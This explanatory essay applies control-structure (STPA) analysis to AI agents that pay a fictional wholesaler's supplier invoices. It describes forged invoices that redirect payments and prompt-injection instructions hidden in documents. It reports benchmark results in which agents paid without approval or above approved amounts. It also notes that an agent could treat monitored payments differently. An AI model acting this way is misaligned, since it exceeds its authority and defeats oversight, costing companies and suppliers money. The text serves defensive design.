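A fictional wholesaler uses two AI agents to pay the 1,200 supplier invoices it receives in an eight-hour day. Its figures are also invented, but the arrangement is realistic. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) describes a system with separate agents for reading invoices, checking them, proposing payments and making them. According to PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say*, a payment agent from the software company Coupa prepared 2,395 payments worth $20.1 million in its first five weeks of use. A person or a separate system still has to release that money, whereas the wholesaler requires this step only for large invoices.

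Suppliers send their invoices by email. The *reading agent* takes the supplier's name, the amount and the bank account from each one, updates the supplier file and adds a payment to a list. The *paying agent* works through the list and instructs the bank. It pays invoices of up to €10,000 immediately, because the wholesaler promises small suppliers same-day payment. Larger invoices wait for a clerk's approval.

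About 15% of the invoices, or 180 a day, are above €10,000. The other 1,020 average €900, so the company pays out about €918,000 a day without anyone looking at the individual payments. A real company of this size would probably have several clerks, but this example uses one to keep the sums simple.

The company wants to prevent two losses: paying someone it does not owe, and failing to pay a supplier on time. The main hazards are a payment on the list with the wrong account or amount, and an invoice still unpaid after its due date.

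### The organisational chart and the control table

The organisational chart looks like this:

- Managing director
  - Finance manager
    - Clerk
  - Head of IT
    - Platform engineer
    - Security engineer on call

The finance manager is accountable for every payment. The chart omits both agents, the senders of invoices, and the supplier of the model that both agents run on.

The analyst makes the control table from the agents' permissions, the bank's list of credentials and interviews with the four people who deal with the agents.

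| Controller | Control actions | What it sees | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | Approves or rejects invoices above €10,000 | Those invoices and their amounts | One large payment at a time, before approving it |
| Finance manager | Writes the payment policy and assigns the clerk's work | Total spending per supplier, once a month | Nothing |
| Platform engineer | Sets the €10,000 limit and both agents' prompts and permissions | An hourly report on payments | Nothing until new settings load overnight |
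| Security engineer on call | Withdraws the agents' credentials | Alerts about logins and network traffic | The paying agent's access to the bank |
| Reading agent | Adds payments to the list and updates the supplier file | Invoices and the supplier file | An invoice it cannot read |
| Paying agent | Instructs the bank | The list, the clerk's approvals and the bank's confirmations | A payment it has not yet sent |

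The model supplier and the invoice senders are outside the boundary. The model supplier can replace the model version that both agents use. A sideways arrow connects the senders' invoices to the reading agent because the invoices are supposed to be only information.

### What the map exposes

Leveson and Thomas write in the *STPA Handbook* that just drawing a control structure can make some flaws obvious. Their examples include controllers who lack the feedback to choose safe actions, and feedback that goes to someone who cannot act on it. The wholesaler has both problems. The security engineer can cut off the paying agent but does not see what it pays, and the platform engineer gets the hourly report but cannot stop a payment that day.

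The finance manager is worse off than either engineer. She has to answer for the payments, but the map has no line between her and the paying agent in either direction. She gets monthly totals weeks after the money has left.

Under her policy, finance decides which invoices need approval. In practice, the decision depends on a threshold in a settings file that the platform engineer edits. The engineer could raise it to €100,000 to clear a backlog without anyone in finance agreeing or even knowing. *Segregation of Duties*, a guide from public auditors, recommends giving each user of financial software exactly the access their job requires. Here the engineer has more access than the job requires, and the finance manager has less.

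The most dangerous line on the map starts at the invoice senders. The reading agent copies the account number from each invoice into the supplier file, so anyone who sends a convincing invoice in a supplier's name can redirect that supplier's next payment. This takes no technical skill, only a copy of an old invoice with a different account number. The senders have no formal authority over the supplier file, but the agent's permissions let them change it through their invoices.

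An attacker could go further and hide instructions to the agent in the document. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that such attacks may never be fully preventable, because a language model has no built-in separation between data and instructions. He recommends safeguards outside the model that limit what it can do. He also passes on a rule from an online discussion that a model processing someone's material should have only that person's privileges. The sender of an invoice has no right to edit the supplier file, so the reading agent should not be able to edit it either.

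Commercial products can be more cautious than the wholesaler. According to Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview*, the company's invoice agent can create a record for a new supplier, but the record stays blocked until a person releases it, usually after someone has phoned the supplier's finance department. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* states that the agent only drafts invoices for people to approve and that users can stop it at any point in a task. The agent handles at most 500 invoices a day, less than half of what the wholesaler receives, and does not match invoices to purchase orders or look for anomalies.

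### Eighty minutes of payments

Suppose an update to the model causes the reading agent to confuse two fields on many invoices, so that wrong amounts start to reach the payment list. The platform engineer may not see this for 60 minutes, until the next hourly report. The engineer rings the security engineer, who is unsure whether IT may halt payments to suppliers and asks the finance manager. That takes 10 minutes. Withdrawing the paying agent's credentials takes another 5, and the bank needs 5 more to start refusing them. The total is 80 minutes:

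- 1,020 payments ÷ 480 minutes = 2.125 payments a minute
- 80 minutes × 2.125 = 170 payments
- 170 × €900 = €153,000

Not all 170 would be wrong, but nobody would have approved any of them individually. This estimate also assumes that the paying agent keeps to its average pace. If the whole day's list were ready at nine in the morning, or a fault made the agent pay invoices repeatedly, it could send far more in 80 minutes.

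Stopping the agent doesn't bring back money that has already gone. Payment Expert (2026) reports that instant euro transfers arrive in under ten seconds, at any hour, and that the EU has made them mandatory for most banks in the euro area. The company can ask for a payment back, and the European Payments Council's *Clarification Paper on SCT and SCT Inst Scheme Rulebooks* (2025) explains how:

| Reason | Time limit for asking | Who can agree to return the money |
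|---|---|---|
| Duplicate or technical error | 10 banking days | The recipient, or the recipient's bank if the law or an agreement allows |
| Fraud | 13 months | The same |
| Wrong account number or amount | 13 months | Only the recipient |

The recipient's bank has 15 banking days to answer. If the recipient does not reply in that time, it counts as a refusal. The bank can also refuse if the account no longer holds enough money. A regular supplier would probably return an overpayment or set it against the next invoice, but a fraudster will have emptied the account.

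### Three unsafe control actions

The analyst could fill many rows for this workflow. These three matter most:

| Unsafe control action | Hazard | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| The reading agent changes a supplier's bank account when an invoice is the only evidence for the change | A payment has the wrong account | The reading agent must not change bank accounts |
| The paying agent sends a payment above €10,000 while the clerk's approval is pending | A payment may have the wrong account or amount | No payment above the limit may reach the bank without an approval for that amount and account |
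| The security engineer withdraws the paying agent's credentials more than 13 minutes after wrong payments begin | Payments with wrong accounts or amounts continue | Someone must be able to stop all payments within 13 minutes |

The 13 minutes are based on the finance manager's decision that the company could bear a loss of about €25,000 from one incident. At €900 a payment and 2.125 payments a minute, payments reach that total in just over 13 minutes.

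A written rule may not be enough to prevent the unsafe change of bank account. In a teaching case from Deloitte, a company wires about $3 million to the wrong account after receiving an emailed request to change a supplier's bank details. Its policy already required staff to call the supplier using contact details from a previously paid invoice.

An agent may pay while approval is pending, even though its prompt tells it to wait. In *Bank-World*, Rupawalla (2026) tested four recent models on tasks in simulated banks, where agents had to get permission through an approval queue before making certain payments. The results below come from nine tasks that Rupawalla audited, and count only the attempts in which the agent carried out the payment or other action.

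| Model | Attempts that broke the approval rule |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 17 of 64 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13 of 63 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 of 61 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0 of 67 |

In 31 of the 41 violations, the agent acted without prior approval. It paid too much in five others and $20.47 less than the approved amount in the remaining five. In one attempt, Gemini read that a revised request was still pending and then transferred $51,800, although its existing approval covered only $43,650. It waited in another attempt at the same task, so a few successful trials are weak evidence that an agent will always wait.

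The tasks were demanding, and some instructions changed partway through, so the wholesaler can't use these rates to predict how often its own agent would pay early. It also shouldn't choose Grok just because its rate was zero, since on a task about returned payments Grok charged the customer twice for the same fees in all eight attempts. Rupawalla concludes that agents should not yet handle financial work unsupervised.

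The stop comes late mainly because the information goes to someone who can't use it, and the person who can act isn't sure they have the right to.

### Shortening the stop

The redesign puts a small program, the *payment gateway*, between the paying agent and the bank. The agent no longer has bank credentials and can pay only through the gateway. A separate monitor compares the bank's confirmations with the payment list and the supplier's history.

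| Delay | Before | After | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 60 minutes | 5 minutes | The monitor runs every five minutes and alerts the security engineer and the finance manager |
| Decision | 10 minutes | 3 minutes | The security engineer, finance manager and clerk may each stop payments without asking anyone |
| Action | 5 minutes | 1 minute | All three have a Stop button that works on the gateway |
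| Delay in taking effect | 5 minutes | 2 minutes | The gateway sends payments in small groups and checks for a stop before each group |
| Total | 80 minutes | 11 minutes | |

About 23 payments worth roughly €21,000 can go out in 11 minutes, which is within the finance manager's limit. The gateway also limits the agent to the day's average pace, so a runaway agent cannot exceed these figures.

Most of the gain comes from the monitor. Adding only the monitor would cut the total to 25 minutes and the exposure to about €48,000, whereas making the other three changes without it would leave 66 minutes and about €126,000. A company that could make only one change should therefore choose the monitor, although the total would still miss the 13-minute target.

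Each change has a cost:

- **The monitor** takes time to build and tune, and it will raise false alarms. If one halts payments for half an hour, about 64 payments worth €57,000 go out late but still on the same day. A greater danger is that frequent false alarms teach people to ignore the real one.
- **The right to stop** costs almost no money, but the finance manager has to accept some needless stops without blaming whoever pressed the button. Only she can restart payments, so she also needs a deputy for her days off.
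- **The Stop button** halts good payments along with bad ones, and someone has to test it regularly.
- **The gateway** is one more thing that can break, and when it does, nobody gets paid. On busy mornings, its speed limit makes some suppliers wait until the afternoon.

The gateway also needs its own box on the map, with a line from whoever can edit its code.

### Closing the other gaps

The company takes away the reading agent's permission to change bank accounts. When an invoice shows a different account from the one on file, the gateway blocks payments to that supplier until a person has confirmed the change. Staff at Wisconsin's public universities may confirm a change using contact details already on record or on an invoice paid before the change was requested (UW System, 2019). Calling the number on the new invoice does not count, because a forger will have put their own number there.

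Banks also provide a partial check. According to *SEPA Instant Credit Transfer*, a page by Austria's central bank (OeNB), banks had to be able to check by October 2025 that the recipient's name matches the account number. That would catch a forged invoice that kept the supplier's name and changed only the account number. It would not help if the forged name and account number matched each other and the reading agent had copied both. The name for the check should therefore come from the supplier file, which the agent can no longer edit.

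If ten suppliers a day appear to change accounts and each confirmation takes ten minutes, the confirmations take 100 minutes of staff time. If the clerk made these confirmations, he would have 260 minutes left for approvals and could check 43 invoices instead of 60. Someone else should make them anyway, because a person who could both change an account and approve a payment to it could steal from the company.

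The finance manager takes over the €10,000 limit. The platform engineer still maintains the software, but a new limit takes effect only when both of them confirm it. This slows changes, including sensible ones, and the finance manager has to learn enough about the setting to know what she is confirming.

The gateway also refuses any payment above the limit unless the clerk has approved that amount and that account, so it matters much less whether the paying agent waits for approval. The drawback is that an invoice corrected after approval must be approved again, which adds to the clerk's queue.

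Finally, each agent gets its own login, as *The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) recommends for agents in small and medium-sized companies. The paper cites a survey in which 68% of organisations could not clearly distinguish an agent's activity from a person's. With separate logins, the company can cut off one agent and leave the other running, but it has more credentials to manage and to withdraw when it retires an agent.

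### The remaining 23 payments

The 23 payments are still exposed because the wholesaler pays small invoices at once. If the gateway held each one for 15 minutes, an 11-minute stop would catch them all, much as holding the texts did at the medical practice. Few suppliers would notice, so this is probably worth doing. The company would have to keep the ordinary delay at 15 minutes even when suppliers complained.

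A hold works only if the monitor detects the problem in time. Duplicates, a sudden rise in amounts and a burst of payments to new accounts are easy to detect. A single false invoice for €900, sent from a real supplier's hacked email account, looks like any other. ITWeb's *Beyond the red flags* makes the same point about anomaly-detection software. The clerk will not see that invoice either, because it is below the limit. The finance manager could have someone check a random sample of small invoices against deliveries each week to find out how common such losses are.

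The wholesaler also doesn't control the model supplier, so, like the medical practice, it should where possible test new versions of the model before using them.

### The clerk's workload

None of these changes gives the clerk more time. The 180 large invoices need 6 minutes each, or 1,080 minutes, and he has 360, so he can properly check only 60 a day. The other 120 are worth more than €1.2 million in total, about eight times the original €153,000 exposure. If he approves them unread to keep suppliers happy, the gateway will let them all through because each has a valid approval.

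This difficulty seems to be common. PYMNTS Intelligence's *Accounts Payable Fraud in the Age of AI*, produced with the payments company Bottomline, surveyed 150 US treasury and finance executives. Only 12% strongly agreed that their approval controls keep up with the speed and volume of payments.

| Option | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hire two more clerks | 3 × 360 = 1,080 minutes, enough for every check | Two salaries, and no slack on busy days |
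| Cut each check to 2 minutes | 180 × 2 = 360 minutes | Better software, and again no slack |
| Raise the limit until only 60 invoices exceed it | 60 × 6 = 360 minutes | 120 payments a day, each above €10,000, go out with no check |
| Let unchecked invoices wait | Nobody approves anything unread | 120 more late invoices every day, or 600 by the end of a week |

Raising the limit would undo much of the redesign. In the 11 minutes it takes to stop it, the agent would send nearly three of those 120 larger payments on average, adding more than €27,000 to an exposure of €21,000. The total would be almost twice what the finance manager was willing to risk.

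Each check could take less time if most of that time is spent looking things up. According to The Paypers' *ApprovalMax launches AI layer for bill approvals*, Dan Schonfeld, the finance chief of a company that sells approval software, says approvers rarely lack the authority to reject a bill but often lack the information. His company's new agent shows them a supplier's history and anything unusual, and cannot approve, reject or change a bill. Schonfeld is promoting a product, but his point fits the clerk, who sees only the invoice and the amount. Software could also compare each invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record before the clerk opens it.

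Even with better screens, the clerk may miss errors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewers cannot reliably catch agents' errors by looking at outputs alone. If the reading agent enters €41,000 for a €14,000 invoice, the clerk will notice only if he opens the original. A two-minute check therefore has to include opening the original, and the company should time the check with real invoices before counting on the saving.

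Whatever it chooses, the company must also decide what happens to an invoice that nobody reaches. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026), a study of workflows built on the automation platform n8n, points out that a good approval step should cover timeouts and missing responses as well as approval and rejection. If the gateway paid after a day without an answer, invoices in the clerk's backlog would bypass the limit. It is safer to keep holding the invoice and alert the finance manager as its due date approaches. She would then see the backlog growing by 120 invoices a day and would probably think two more salaries worth paying.

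## Testing a control map and keeping it accurate

The wholesaler's finance manager might hire two clerks because of a map that one analyst drew in a few days. Before hiring them, she could reasonably ask whether a second analyst would have found the same dangers. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment and systems, have tested STPA on much the same question.

### Would two analysts find the same risks?

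Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*, compared STPA with EAST-BL and Net-HARMS, two other methods for predicting risks across a whole system of people and equipment. Three groups of participants applied the methods on two occasions. The researchers measured reliability (whether people found the same risks the second time) and validity (whether those risks matched a benchmark analysis). Participants identified the most risks with STPA. All three methods scored weak to moderate on both measures, with no statistically significant difference between them.

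In a paper on Net-HARMS alone, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2021), in *Testing the Reliability and Validity of Net-HARMS*, used a score called the Matthews correlation coefficient. It is 1 for a perfect match with the benchmark and 0 for a result no better than chance:

(hits × correct rejections − false alarms × misses) ÷ √[(hits + false alarms) × (hits + misses) × (correct rejections + false alarms) × (correct rejections + misses)]

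Suppose the benchmark for the medical practice contains 20 real risks among 100 possibilities, and an analyst reports 20 risks, of which 10 are right. That gives 10 hits, 10 false alarms, 10 misses and 70 correct rejections. The score is 600 ÷ 1,600, or about 0.38. If the researchers had counted 1,000 possibilities instead of 100, the same report would have scored 0.49, so the score depends partly on how many harmless possibilities they include.

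The benchmark can also be wrong. In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat, Salmon and Goode compared two groups' Net-HARMS results with an analysis that two of them had written and outside experts had reviewed. Individuals in both groups did poorly, but when experts looked at the "false alarms", they judged that some might be credible risks that the benchmark had left out.

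Validity improved significantly when Dallat and colleagues pooled the analyses. This may be because each analyst finds some risks that others miss. If three analysts each find 40% of the risks independently, together they find 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. In practice the gain will be smaller, because colleagues tend to overlook the same things. Pooling also combines everyone's false alarms, so someone has to sort through the list.

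Newer tests have found largely similar results. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, had 30 expert analysts spend 180 hours on three methods for explaining accidents, including CAST, the one based on STAMP. All three again scored weak to moderate, though analysts agreed with each other significantly more when they used CAST. Hulme, Stanton and Walker, in *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, compared the same three methods with an expert analysis and concluded that their validity was not satisfactory.

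STPA performed best of the four methods compared in McCormack, Read and Hulme's *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, with the highest hit rate and the second-lowest false alarm rate. But only one analyst used each method, so the result may reflect who used STPA.

These studies scored risks or causes of accidents, not control maps, and none was about AI agents. Two analysts may well agree more about a map than about a list of risks, because they can check many of the map's lines against permissions and logs. Still, the finance manager should expect a second analyst to find some dangers that the first missed.

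### Useful without being reliable

Companies that use STPA tend to be more enthusiastic about it than these scores suggest. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) reports that in a Google pilot, two engineers working part time for five months found defects that, if fixed early, would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) reports that the company's analyses of some of its most complex systems each took engineer-weeks and found hundreds of scenarios before they led to an outage.

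Google engineer Theo Klein gives a smaller example in Google's *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*. Developers had designed a program to add road closures to Google Maps, and reviewers had approved the design. The program compared each new file of closures with the previous file and added whatever was new. But if it failed to add one closure, the next two files would both contain it, the comparison would show no difference, and drivers would head onto a road closed for a parade. The program used the last file as its process model, when it should have used the current state of the map. Five engineers spent about 27 hours in total and found seven design flaws, which they fixed by rewriting the design document.

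These are Google's accounts of its own programme, and no other team spent the same 27 hours on an ordinary design review for comparison. Still, the road-closure flaw was real and easy to fix, and finding it was useful even if another team would have found it too.

The absence of a problem from the analysts' list is reassuring only if the method is reliable enough that a second team would probably have come up with the same list. Klein says that his team analysed about 20% of the control structure, and that Google rarely completes an STPA because the early part of the analysis finds so much. This is a sensible use of engineers' time, but it doesn't fit well with a slide from Klein (2025) that calls the method's output a comprehensive list of the ways a system can have a loss.

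Comparing two independent analyses gives a rough estimate of how many dangers both missed. Suppose one analyst at the practice finds 12 dangers, another finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. Multiplying the two counts and dividing by the overlap, as ecologists do to estimate animal populations from two samples, gives 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20 dangers in total. The analysts have found 16, so about four remain. With only two in common, the estimate would be 60, and 40 would remain. The calculation assumes that every danger is equally easy to spot, which is never quite true, so the real number is probably higher. A small overlap is still a good reason to keep looking.

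Poor execution can make an analysis useless as well as unreliable. In *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*, Thomas and Young (2026) audited a government-funded STPA of an important information system after several years of disappointing results. They used SAE J3307, a standard published in March 2025 that sets out what an STPA must contain. Of its 70 items, 57 scored zero out of three and none scored three. The engineers were talented and used STPA's vocabulary, but had skipped most of the required work. They had no experienced facilitator, no formal training and no plan for reviews.

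Some of the work predates the standard, so the scores look harsher than they should. Thomas also helped to develop STPA, and people who sell or teach a method have an interest in blaming its failures on the users. But the audit shows that a diagram with the right boxes and arrows is little evidence that the analysis behind it is sound. Google has had similar trouble. Holthaus reports in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that engineers in a two-day workshop struggled to choose the right level of detail for a control structure, and that most people who took a later course on the whole method did not go on to analyse their own systems.

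### Four checks against the workflow

Anyone with a finished map can check it without repeating the analysis.

People at each level should review the lines on the map that touch their own work, since the managers Krackhardt and Hanson surveyed were often wrong about ties further away. Asking "When did you last refuse a batch, and what happened?" will get a better answer than asking "Can you refuse a batch?" Thomas and Young interviewed the office running the programme, the team doing the analysis and the teams next to it. At the medical practice, the manager might say the contractor can always disable the agent, while the contractor says the contract covers only weekdays.

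The analyst can test the map against the logs by picking 30 appointments at random and following each from first booking to last change. Every event should fit a line on the map. If all 30 cases fit, the analyst can be about 95% confident that fewer than one case in ten uses a missing line. Because the sample could still miss rarer gaps, it is worth adding cases that are likely to be unusual, such as complaints, reversed changes and anything that happened at night. For example, a change at three in the morning from an account that is not on the map would reveal a missing controller.

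The analyst should compare the permissions drawn on the map with each account's effective permissions, which are everything the account can do through group memberships, inherited roles and any keys within its reach. For instance, the map of the wholesaler's redesigned workflow shows that the reading agent cannot change a supplier's bank account. If the agent's login still belongs to a group that can edit the supplier file, the agent can still make that change, and the danger that existed before the redesign remains.

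| | The account can do it | The account cannot do it |
|---|---|---|
| On the map | The line holds, though perhaps nobody uses it | Someone is relying on a power that does not exist |
| Not on the map | A hidden controller: remove the right or draw the line | Nothing to do |

In a **drill**, somebody tries to stop the workflow while a colleague times it. The wholesaler could set up an account of its own as a fictional supplier, add some wrong payments to it, and time how long they take to stop. On paper, the stop takes 11 minutes. Suppose the drill takes 19 because the alert arrives on the finance manager's day off and her deputy has no Stop button. At 2.125 payments a minute, about 40 payments worth €36,000 would have gone out, more than the €25,000 she was willing to lose.

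The first drill should be announced in advance, and a later one should surprise everyone except a person who can call it off. Drills should include restarting the work, which may take longer than stopping it. A drill may also make the next real stop easier, because staff will have pressed the stop button once without getting into trouble.

### Maps drafted by language models

A language model can turn a folder of policies, prompts and permission files into a draft map within minutes. Mylius argues that a systematic method makes it possible to hand more of the analysis to such models and so take work off human experts. Carlucci and colleagues already did this with their loss scenarios. The saving could be large, but a draft map can look complete and still be wrong, so a person has to check several things:

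- **Evidence for each line.** The model should attach the sentence or setting behind every line, and a person should open a good sample of them. From "changes to urgent visits are reviewed daily", a model may well draw a line from a doctor whom nobody has appointed.
- **Missing controllers.** The draft can contain only what the files contain. If the practice arranged its contractor's access by telephone, the contractor will be missing.
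- **Independence.** The agent on the map should not draft the map or be able to edit it. A second model from the same supplier may share its blind spots.
- **Hostile text.** A forged letter in the folder could contain instructions to the model that draws the map.

Jeffrey Snover, another Google engineer, says in the company's podcast that when his colleagues ask a team what its system is for, they often get silence. That silence is useful because it shows that nobody has settled the goal. A language model will nearly always give a plausible answer instead, and even if the team checks that answer, it may never have the argument it needed about the goal.

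Models are probably more useful for keeping a map current than for drawing the first one. After each settings change, a model could draft a new map and list how it differs from the approved one. A person would then judge a few differences instead of a whole diagram, but changes not recorded in the files would still go unnoticed.

### When to reopen a map

Controls drift even when nobody decides to weaken them, so a yearly review will often come too late. Certain events should reopen the map at once:

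| Event | What may now be wrong |
|---|---|
| The supplier replaces the model | The agent's behaviour, and any monitoring tuned to the old model |
| Someone changes a permission, a prompt or a tool | What the agent can reach, and whether a stop still covers it |
| The volume of work grows | Whether reviewers still have time to check |
| Someone leaves, changes job or goes on long leave | Stop authority, deputies, and knowledge that nobody wrote down |
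| A loss, a near miss or an unexpected stop | Whatever the map failed to predict |

Only the part of the map that the event affects needs rechecking. If the practice replaces its receptionist, someone should check the new receptionist's training, login and lines in the map, but not how the server applies a batch.

Growing volume is the easiest of these to miss because it doesn't happen on a particular date. Checking 108 routine changes a day already takes 54 of the receptionist's 60 spare minutes. If volume grew by only 11%, to 120 changes, checking would take the full hour and she would have no time to check any more.

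Leveson's answer to gradual change is to watch the assumptions on which the safety of a system rests. A *leading indicator* is a warning sign that appears before a loss. Many organisations choose theirs from whatever they already count, such as minor incidents. Leveson derives them from the assumptions instead. For each assumption, people decide how to keep it true, how to limit the damage if it fails, and what would show that it is failing. For the practice, the list might begin like this:

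| Assumption | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Reception has time to check every routine change | More than 115 changes a day for a week | The manager lowers the agent's daily limit |
| The surgeon's latest date is in the book | Any wound check without a date | Reception rings the surgeon's office |
| The contractor can be reached on a Saturday | Nobody answers a monthly test call | The manager arranges a second contact |
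| The server refuses late wound checks | It accepts one planted in a test record | Reception switches to working by hand |
| The model has not changed | The version number in the server's log is different | The manager has someone rerun last month's cancellations as a test |

Each warning sign needs someone responsible for watching it. In 2021, a Google program that trims unused computing quotas received a usage figure for one important service that was far too low, and it scheduled a cut to that service's quota. The system held the cut for several weeks so that people could object, but Falzone and Treynor Sloss write that nobody was told about it, and it caused a significant outage when it took effect. Holthaus describes what appears to be the same case and adds that the signs were visible but no engineer was monitoring them. The practice's 15-minute hold on texts would be equally useless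 if the server's flags went to a screen that nobody looks at.

### What regulators ask for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it goes wrong, avoid relying on it too much, override it, and stop it safely with a stop button or similar control. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These organisations must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend it if it poses a serious risk.

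EU legislators have agreed to postpone the date when both articles start to apply. For the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, the date moves from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law, it moves from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. An agent that only moves appointments or one that pays invoices is probably not high-risk, but software that ranks emergency patients by urgency is listed as high-risk.

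Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), published examples of good and poor practice with AI on 19 October 2026. The publication contains 20 short case studies and creates no new requirements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) reports that the FCA encourages firms to keep inventories of their AI agents so they can monitor and manage them. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 firms that fully answered a survey by the FCA and the Bank of England had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out.

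An inventory of the wholesaler's two agents could be accurate without showing that the platform engineer controls the €10,000 limit or that any invoice sender can redirect a payment. Other parts of the FCA's publication come closer to asking for a map. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) reports that some firms had deployed AI before setting up governance, and that when risks emerged there was no clear route for raising them or challenging decisions. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA wants functions such as compliance and internal audit to have the authority to intervene. The article adds its own advice that firms should map where they use AI, including through suppliers.

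| Expectation | What a control map supplies | What it cannot supply |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14: people can override and halt the system | Who can stop what, and what the stop reaches | A stop that works, and proof from drills |
| AI Act, Article 26: overseers are competent and have authority | Each overseer's role, authority and feedback | Their training and enough time for the job |
| AI Act, Article 26: monitoring and logs | Who receives which information | The logs themselves |
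| FCA: an inventory of agents | Each agent's powers, and who directs it | Agents that nobody has reported |
| FCA: clear routes for raising problems | The path from whoever sees trouble to whoever can act | Evidence that staff use it |
| FCA: planning for changes to suppliers' models | Which workflows depend on which supplier | A fallback, and a contract that promises notice |

The map would therefore be good evidence that a firm had thought about oversight, but weak evidence that the oversight works. Lewis Silkin reports the FCA's warning that adding human review does not automatically reduce risk and can create false comfort. The FCA also found firms that did not adapt their monitoring as their systems changed, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026), and it expects firms to report significant AI failures and near misses. A firm that dates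 its map and records each event that led it to review the map will find it easier to answer the FCA's questions about oversight and monitoring than one that drew a good map only once.

### What a published map gives away

A map detailed enough for a regulator is also useful to a fraudster. The wholesaler's map would show that invoices up to €10,000 go out without approval, that the monitor runs every five minutes, and which three people can press Stop. A fraudster would send invoices for €9,900 and might phone one of the three to keep them busy. A list of known gaps would help a fraudster even more.

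Carlucci and colleagues' two levels of disclosure also work for control maps. The public version can name the roles that direct and stop each agent and confirm that someone has tested the stops. The internal version adds the thresholds, timings, accounts and unfixed weaknesses, and an auditor can read it under a duty of confidence. Any extra copy could leak, so it may be better to let the auditor read it on the company's premises than to send it.

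The agents should not be able to read the internal version either. An agent that can read which payments the finance team samples could handle those payments differently, and an agent that reads incoming invoices could be tricked into sending the map to an attacker. If the wholesaler keeps its map in the same shared folder as its invoices, the agent that reads the invoices may already have access to it.
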